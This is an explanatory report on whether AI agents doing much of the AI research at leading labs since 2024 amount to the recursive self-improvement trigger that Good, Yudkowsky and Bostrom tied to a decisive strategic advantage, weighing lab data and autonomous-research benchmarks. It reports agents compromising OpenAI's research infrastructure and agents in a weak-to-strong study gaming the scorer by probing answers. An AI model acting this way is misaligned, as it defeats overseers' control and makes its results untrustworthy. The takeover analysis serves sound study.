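# Does AI-assisted AI research since 2024 count as the recursive self-improvement trigger?

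## What did forecasts of a decisive lead say would have to happen first?

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to the 1960s. In the 2000s and 2010s, several writers predicted that the project where this process first takes hold will gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to prevail over all others. AI now does much of the work of building AI. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps towards a given goal, produce most of the code at the leading laboratories and run many of the experiments there. Several developers nonetheless remain close together. The prediction may have been wrong, or AI may not yet be improving itself in the sense the forecasters had in mind, in which case the closeness of rivals is not evidence against the prediction.

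The forecast is conditional, so its outcome should follow once a condition, the trigger, is met. Suppose an engineer warns that a road will flood if the river beside it passes three metres. A dry road refutes the warning if the river is at three and a half metres, but doesn't test it if the river is at two. If one gauge reads 3.2 metres and another, a mile downstream, reads 2.6, we need to know which gauge the engineer meant. Forecasters of a decisive lead described the trigger in several ways, so whether it has been met can depend on which description is used.

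### The condition, from Good to Bostrom

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), reprints the central passage of Good's paper.

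Good set a very demanding condition, that machines be superior to humans in everything. He predicted that they would then leave human intelligence far behind, but the passage mentions no rival projects and doesn't predict that one project would leave the others behind.

Yudkowsky thought Good's condition was sufficient, "but far more than necessary". His evidence was natural selection, which has no foresight and cannot write a computer science paper, but still produced human intelligence by searching through a vast number of organisms. A designer can therefore be stupid in most respects and still produce something clever. An AI might be less intelligent than human computer scientists but more efficient than evolution and, unlike evolution, able to use each improvement immediately in its search for the next. Yudkowsky guessed that recursive self-improvement would start somewhere between an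 improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel. Such an AI could be very good at computer science and still poor at manipulating people, so a present-day system's failure at some ordinary human skill does not settle whether the trigger has occurred.

Yudkowsky also allowed for a less dramatic possibility, in which an early AI trying to improve itself would be like mice trying to modify mice, and would do no better than chance. Human researchers would then have to keep making the improvements themselves until the system could do computer science at a human level, because before then it could contribute little to its own improvement.

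If general superiority is unnecessary, something else must mark the start. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, in a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that what matters is whether the AI changes the thing that does the improving. An AI that writes a chess program is doing ordinary work. But if it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can install the new algorithm in itself, and the improved system then works on the next problem.

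Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate what changes when the output of a process becomes its input. A bond that pays $10 a year returns $30 over three years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the returns compound. Growth by a fixed amount, y = m·t, becomes growth in proportion to what is already there, dy/dt = m·y, which is exponential. Yudkowsky did not believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

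Yudkowsky did not count humanity's millennia of progress through farming and science as recursive self-improvement. He argued that inventing science is different from rewriting one's neural circuitry, and that the two needed separate names before anyone argued about whether they behaved alike. He also thought that most self-improvement loops soon stop producing gains. A compiler run on its own code speeds itself up once, by perhaps 50%, and never again. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes and then stalled. He expected an AI with real ability either to stall in the same way or to make an enormous jump, since smooth, moderate improvement would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He placed the main break at the point where an AI can do AI theory, meaning that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its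 own source code.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the same question in terms of k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k stands for the return on reinvested improvement, and he outlined three cases. If k is below 1, each further gain takes exponentially more work and progress flattens, which he called a "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, the whole economy grows faster and no single AI matters much. He called this "combustion" and attributed the view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the result is an "explosion".

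The same k can produce manageable growth or a disaster, depending on how long each cycle takes. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. With the same k among the neutrons that arrive at once, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself only through training runs lasting months would resemble the slower case, even if each improvement led to more than one further improvement.

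The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the line elsewhere. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to spread the idea of a decisive lead, Bostrom named a point called the crossover, beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from the work of others on it. The crossover belongs to a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

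Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. It can come from the system itself, the people who run the project, or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort one unit of improvement takes. Suppose people supply a constant 100 units of effort a year while the AI's contribution grows.

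| AI's effort | AI's share of all effort | Yearly improvement, recalcitrance 10 | Yearly improvement, recalcitrance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 20% | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 300 | 75% | 40 | 20 |

The crossover comes just after the AI's effort reaches 100. Progress is then twice as fast as people alone would manage, which is a large change but not an explosion. If the remaining problems have meanwhile become twice as hard, the yearly improvement is still 10, the same as before the AI contributed. The crossover matters because most of the effort now grows with the system's own ability, so each improvement increases the total effort available for the next. Bostrom expected this growth to outpace any rise in recalcitrance.

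Effort in this formula is hard to measure. An AI that types nine-tenths of the code while people choose every experiment may supply well under half of the optimization power, if progress depends mainly on which experiments are chosen. A laboratory that buys its chips and reads its competitors' papers also benefits from many improvements that neither its staff nor its AI produced, all of which belong on the "others" side of Bostrom's line.

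### How a takeoff becomes a lead

None of this by itself gives one project an advantage over another. For that, Bostrom needed a second step, which Katja Grace summarized in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. Bostrom calls a decisive lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project gains one if its lead over the next project grows large enough. The size of that lead depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and on how far the followers lag behind the leading project. In past technological races, that lag has run from a few months to a few years.

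Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes, hours or days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries). The difference matters a great deal in a hypothetical case where a takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, about a thousandfold in all, and a rival follows the same path six months behind.

These examples assume that a rival begins its takeoff six months after the leader and that a takeoff multiplies capability a thousandfold. If a takeoff lasts ten days, the leader finishes more than five months before the rival begins and holds the full thousandfold advantage until then. If it lasts twenty months, capability doubles every two months, so the two takeoffs overlap and the leader is three doublings, or eight times, ahead. If it lasts twenty years, capability doubles every two years and the leader is about 19% ahead. Bostrom therefore thought that a fast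 takeoff would almost certainly involve one project alone, that a slow one would probably involve several projects at the same time, and that a moderate one could go either way. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

Bostrom's condition therefore includes speed. AI could pass the crossover, or even do all of the research, without producing a decisive lead if the takeoff were long compared with the lag. Yudkowsky was even more explicit about speed. He argued against Hanson that there would be a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

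In the discussion under the summary, Grace addressed the period before the crossover. She pointed out that if most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as quickly. On Bostrom's account, therefore, a project whose AI supplies a fifth of the effort has no particular reason to be pulling ahead of the rest of the world.

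The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, doubted that a takeoff would give one project a decisive lead. New technologies usually spread, because the owner of a useful one earns more by selling or leasing it widely than by keeping it. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the method is good enough to make up for the difference in size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, because controlling the right part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough, and because it could steal what it did not make. Christiano replied that theft gives a project an advantage only if it is better at stealing than everyone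 else, and that a firm that suddenly became rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated.

Christiano's number depends heavily on the budget. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredfold jump, which is still enormous but far less remote. A larger budget does not weaken the point about diffusion in this way.

### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

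Hanson objected to the "local" half of Yudkowsky's claim six years before Bostrom's book appeared. He was willing to believe that AI would make the world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that the growth would happen inside one machine or one firm.

His comparison was with cities. New technology allows better city designs, but it arrives gradually and no city is suddenly far better than the rest, because a city consists of innumerable parts that depend on one another and nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. Hanson thought minds were like this too. The bare ability to alter one's own workings does not bring the wisdom to alter them usefully. He also looked to history, and credited the industrial revolution to the growth of networks of specialists and not to the arrival of scientific thinking as such. If AI develops in the same manner, many systems with different strengths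 will trade knowledge and skills, and together they will speed up an economy that no one of them could carry. (That last picture is Yudkowsky's reconstruction of Hanson's view, and he warned that he might have it wrong.)

Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it hard to trade what is in their minds. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it and build further thoughts on that concept, in what amount to different languages. Improvements to code are even harder to trade, because an AI can modify its own program much more easily than it can sell the modification to a system with a different design. Improvements would therefore tend to stay with the AI that made them, as would the gains that compound from them. Yudkowsky argued that AIs clever enough to adopt one another's algorithms would already be able to do AI theory, and that by then the takeoff should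 have started somewhere. As evidence, he cited the AI programs of 2008, which shared almost nothing of what they had learned.

That evidence is now out of date, because the leading systems are large language models of broadly similar design, and a training method that works for one has a fair chance of working for another. Yudkowsky had conceded part of the point by 2013. He had moved "significantly" towards taking a shared takeoff seriously in response to Hanson's arguments and to the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms.

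He also had a better way of stating the dispute, which was to ask whether AI would resemble competing countries or diverging species. Knowledge helps produce more knowledge, but the richest country does not pull ever further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders and a country that is behind can import it easily. China was then growing at around 8% a year and Australia at 3%. The ancestors of humans did pull ever further ahead of chimpanzees, because useful genes could not pass from one line to the other.

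Yudkowsky still leaned towards the chimpanzees, mainly because he expected the returns to be so large that little else would matter. In the most extreme case, which he did not find plausible, a simple trick yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and a competitor could find it in that time only by an absurd coincidence. In his more serious version, the nearest competitor is seven days behind, but ability spikes so sharply near the end of the process that this lag becomes a huge gap in ability. The leading AI can then shut its competitors down or limit their growth. In Bostrom's terms, the takeoff is very fast relative to the lag between competitors.

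### Four readings of the trigger

These writers agreed that AI would have to improve AI, but differed on how much of the work it would have to do and whether that work would have to produce results. Their texts support four readings of the trigger.

On the assistance reading, the trigger has occurred once AI does a substantial part of the work of AI research. The best support for this reading is Bostrom's formula, in which every unit of useful effort from the AI speeds up progress, even well before the crossover. Yudkowsky's argument that a system less able than its makers could set off an intelligence explosion adds a little support. The support is still thin, because neither writer predicted a decisive lead from partial help. Yudkowsky also refused to call farming and science self-improvement, so he probably wouldn't have counted a programmer using a very good tool.

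On the crossover reading, the trigger is the point where most further improvement begins to come from AI's own work rather than people's. This is almost word for word Bostrom's definition, so it has the clearest textual support of the four readings. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because effort is difficult to count.

The full-automation reading requires AI that can design and build its successor without people. This reading most naturally comes from Good's passage, in which the machine does the designing and human invention ends, although Good's machine also surpasses people at everything else. Yudkowsky's 2008 threshold, an AI that can do AI theory, is similar.

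None of that is enough under the explosion reading, which is based on Yudkowsky's discussion of k. On this reading, the trigger occurs only when the feedback alone makes progress keep accelerating.

AI has to do a substantial part of the work before it can do most of it, but full automation and explosion could arrive in either order. A laboratory might run without human researchers and still not produce an explosion, if each gain took exponentially more effort than the one before. The feedback might also become self-sustaining while people still did some part of the research that AI did badly. If the trigger is AI assistance, it has very probably occurred already, and the forecast of a decisive lead looks wrong because rivals are still close. But close rivals could be what the forecasters would have expected at this stage if the trigger is an explosion.

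A further premise, separate from all four, is that the gains must stay inside one project for long enough to matter. This would fail if AI research became fully automatic at five companies in the same season, or if it became explosive at one and leaked to the others within weeks through departing staff, published papers or theft. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff would stay local if there were few leading projects, they published little, and the first to get past k = 1 did so through an algorithmic improvement it had not shared. He thought local and shared takeoffs might be so closely balanced that policy could determine which one happened.

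Whether a very capable AI gives anyone a decisive lead also depends on who owns it. Grace noted that the copies of one AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity but work for many different parties. In that case nobody would hold a decisive lead, regardless of how the AI became so capable.

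## What work do AI agents now do inside the leading labs?

Which of the four readings fits the present depends on what AI does inside the companies that build it. Most of the evidence comes from those companies, which sell the agents they describe and so have a reason to describe them favorably. But they have also published some unflattering numbers, such as how often a person has to step in.

### From suggested lines to agents that work for hours

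In 2024 AI mostly helped programmers by making suggestions. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how this changed among the company's own staff. At first they asked a chatbot for a few lines of code and pasted the answer into a text editor. In February 2025 Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, which removed the need to copy and paste. Agents now work for hours and hand parts of a job to other agents.

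Before Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically.

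Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If Claude wrote four-fifths of that code, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who have handed most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing 60% more code by hand than before, so AI probably wrote much of that fifth too.

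In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its strongest models, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. This estimates labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

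The AI-written share of Google's new code has risen similarly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review the results. These figures cover all of Google, including many products unrelated to building AI models, so they are better evidence about programming than about AI research. Google's best example, a complex code migration that took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier, also had a clear goal from the start. The Decoder adds, citing Business Insider, that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may use Anthropic's Claude Code. So at least some of the benefit of one laboratory's agents goes to a direct rival, as Hanson would have expected.

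OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, added up across agents running at the same time, including those started by other agents. The figure measures running time, not research, so an hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding a serious bug.

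By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from modest use in January. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Because use is so uneven, a minority of researchers may account for most of those 3.1 workdays. OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure.

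### Six phases of AI research

Totals like these don't show which parts of research the agents are doing. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a way to find out. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computers. So Epoch wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

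Epoch also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch admits that the ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

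**Decide.** This phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and agents do very little of it. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's phases, every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes, which are a poor measure of decisions. Cancelling a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made every decision. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them.

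The main evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, said on a company podcast in November 2026 that the laboratory's agents control part of its computing power, choose which experiments to run with it and manage the budget (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The experiments are for the next Gemini, so agents are making some of the decisions that shape their successor. DeepMind has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or what the experiments are about. Choosing between experiments within a fixed budget is also a smaller decision than settling what the next Gemini should be, and *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu described each generation as a hand-built one-off.

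Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. On the podcast he said that it was still some way off, which makes sense if he meant something closer to full automation. A few days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which he called it a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is the assistance reading. The two statements can both be true, but a headline about either could mislead a reader who has the other meaning in mind.

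Agents now play a larger part in design, the work of turning a goal into a plan. Anthropic's engineers can give Claude a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. In research, the division of labour is less settled. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. But Anthropic has also had Claude devise and run whole experiments, with strong results, on a problem that people had chosen.

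In earlier interviews with AI researchers, Epoch AI found that coming up with a hypothesis is quick and implementing it takes most of the time. Agents can therefore do most of the work in a project without coming up with the hypothesis, which determines whether the project was worth doing.

**Building** includes making datasets and writing code, which most of the code-share figures measure. Research and infrastructure code was already the largest category of agent work at OpenAI in January 2026, and it has grown since. Anthropic's staff do not all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

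Agents nonetheless had one of their weakest results in building. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimate, published by OpenAI in November 2026, that agents succeeded without human help on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent can write nearly all of a program and still need a person to get it working, so a high share of AI-written code is compatible with a great deal of human steering.

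**Run.** Agents are much better at running experiments and training models. OpenAI reported in the same update that they had a 79% unaided success rate at monitoring training runs, which means noticing when something goes wrong and getting the run back on course. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a few lines of explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two or three days.

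In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the period. A researcher with more chips could run more experiments even without agents, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from agents and how much from added computing power.

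How much work agents do also depends on how far a laboratory trusts them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it placed further limits on Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers made up about 85% of the loss by using other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Anthropic, too, reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

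**Analyse.** There is less evidence about interpreting results. DeepMind's agents evaluate the experiments they run, according to Schock. Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

Agents have replaced some conversations between colleagues. OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. An Anthropic employee missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another. Epoch points out that some communication tasks may never need automating, because AI systems might not need to write each other memos.

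Agents are finishing more tasks alone, but still fewer than half. EconoTimes reports that on OpenAI tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successes on these longer tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

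These rates cover only tasks researchers chose to give an agent, so they do not mean agents could do 35% of all day-long research tasks. Researchers presumably keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong. They may also hand over harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise in the success rate would understate that improvement. The scoring adds some uncertainty, since OpenAI used an AI classifier for its September figures. Anthropic likewise had Claude judge its own sessions, and reported a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

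OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is important because, judging by the success rates, agents still need help with most day-long tasks. They can still be very useful, particularly if a researcher can run several at once.

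### Why code and hours overstate the gain

Suppose agents make coding eight times faster. Research as a whole speeds up by much less, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of working time that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time that agents speed up | Gain if that work is 8 times faster | Gain if that work takes no time |
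|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |

An eightfold gain in coding alone would produce the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's poll only if coding had taken up about 86% of people's time. That seems high for research staff. The fourfold figure could still be right if agents also save a lot of time on running and debugging experiments, as OpenAI's data suggest they do. Anthropic has already seen the effect that Amdahl's law describes, because human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

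The amount of code produced also doesn't measure its value. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes did not save the company four years of an engineer's time. Software developers everywhere are producing more code in the same way. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for roughly 14 billion in 2026, but that increase doesn't show that software is improving fourteen times as fast.

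Hours of agent work have a similar weakness as a measure, and the choice between the assistance and crossover readings depends on it. At 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one, agents supply about 76% of the hours in OpenAI's research organization. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, the company would have passed Bostrom's crossover in the summer of 2026, at least for work done in-house. But Bostrom weighted effort by its quality. On August's figures, an agent's hour would have to be worth about a third of a person's for the two contributions to be equal. An hour spent watching a training run may well meet that standard if it frees an hour of someone's time, but it seems much less likely to contribute a third as much to the next model as an hour spent choosing the right experiment. OpenAI's data cannot establish how much an agent's hour is worth relative to a researcher's.

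People's estimates of how much faster AI has made them can be badly wrong, because they have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

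METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study whose data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. The earlier finding of a slowdown is still a good reason to distrust polls, but it is no longer a reason to think that AI slows programmers down.

METR also concluded that its trial design had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others joined but left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The remaining tasks were ones where AI made less difference, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

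The second problem was that many developers had begun to run several agents at once. A developer who needs two hours for each of three tasks without AI might finish all three in three hours by running an agent on each at the same time. A trial that times each task separately would record three hours per task, a 50% slowdown, although the total time fell from six hours to three.

METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This kind of study doesn't require anyone to stop using AI, and it can follow several agents at once. But it still needs an estimate of how long the work would have taken a person without AI, and fewer and fewer people at the labs do any work that way.

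## Can AI carry out AI research without people?

Researchers at the labs choose which tasks to hand over to AI and step in when an agent gets stuck, so records of their daily work can't show how close AI is to meeting the full-automation reading. Several groups have therefore given agents a research problem, left them alone with it for hours or days, and compared their results with people's. The agents beat people easily on some problems and made almost no progress on others.

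### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

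The figure of 52 times depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. A person who kept going for a week would presumably also get past 4 times. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all began with the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in eleven months.

Agents have much more trouble improving code that people have already worked on for years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In a July 2026 study, METR gave agents the code that held the record in March, at about 86 seconds, and let each of six models spend up to $10,000 on AI use and computing time over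 five days.

To compare the agents with people, METR estimated the cost of the volunteers' progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record. It found that each further 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget.

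Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. By the same estimate, people would have made training about 4% faster for $10,000.

These horizons are very rough. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1% gain costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs them $1,000. The human estimate also leaves out chips, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and the published research that volunteers borrowed from. These omissions make the agents look worse than they are. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of Opus 4.8's changes, worth about 60% of its gain, and thought the agents had mostly adjusted settings in ways that would be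 less useful for other models.

The horizon defines full automation fairly precisely, at least for one problem. Agents have tended to do well on small budgets and then stop producing new ideas, which is why people overtake them as spending rises. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon, and it would never make sense to hire a person instead.

Newer models seem to take longer to run out of ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in August 2026, without internet access, on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after the first day and made the other half of its progress during the following week. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed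 8%.

Opus 4.8 looks much better in Prime Intellect's study than in METR's, and the different starting points probably explain most of the gap. METR's agents had to beat the record, whereas Prime Intellect's were catching up with it. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and all the successful techniques resembled published ones.

Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the best ones ran experiments better. They reran experiments that gave borderline results before relying on them, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, even if their own bug had caused it.

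### Choosing the next step

In a speedrun the agent always knows what it is trying to improve, but much of research consists of smaller decisions about what to try next, often when it isn't clear what has gone wrong. Anthropic tested various Claude models on such decisions, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. The models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

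Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when its researchers made poor decisions, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. A model with worse judgement could still suggest something better at such moments.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Which of the two results matters more depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they do so at a fraction f of all moments, and the 20% holds for Mythos Preview, then

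share of moments at which the model has the better idea = 0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

| How often the researcher goes wrong | How often the model has the better idea |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

So the model would match the researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely. This calculation is crude because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The judge also had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. That probably helped the models at the first set of moments and the researchers at the second.

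The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Suggestions of this quality could also be useful as a second opinion. But researchers usually don't know when they are about to make a mistake, and one who always took the model's advice would give up many good decisions.

### Projects with a score to climb

The most impressive result for AI agents working alone comes from a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a version of this problem in which a strong model is trained on labels from a weak one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

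In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days on it and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. Within five days they reached 0.97, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 in total.

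The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two authors were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test. Some cheated, for example by changing a single answer and using the change in score to work out which answer was correct. None of the authors had predicted the tricks the agents used, and attempts to block them led the agents to find others.

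People had a larger part in the project than a reader might infer from the score. They chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When they left out those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

The methods also worked inconsistently in new settings. The best one worked on mathematics and coding data as well as on the chat data where the agents had found it, but a second worked only on the mathematics. The authors then tried another successful method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It produced an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly and that a better attempt might have worked.

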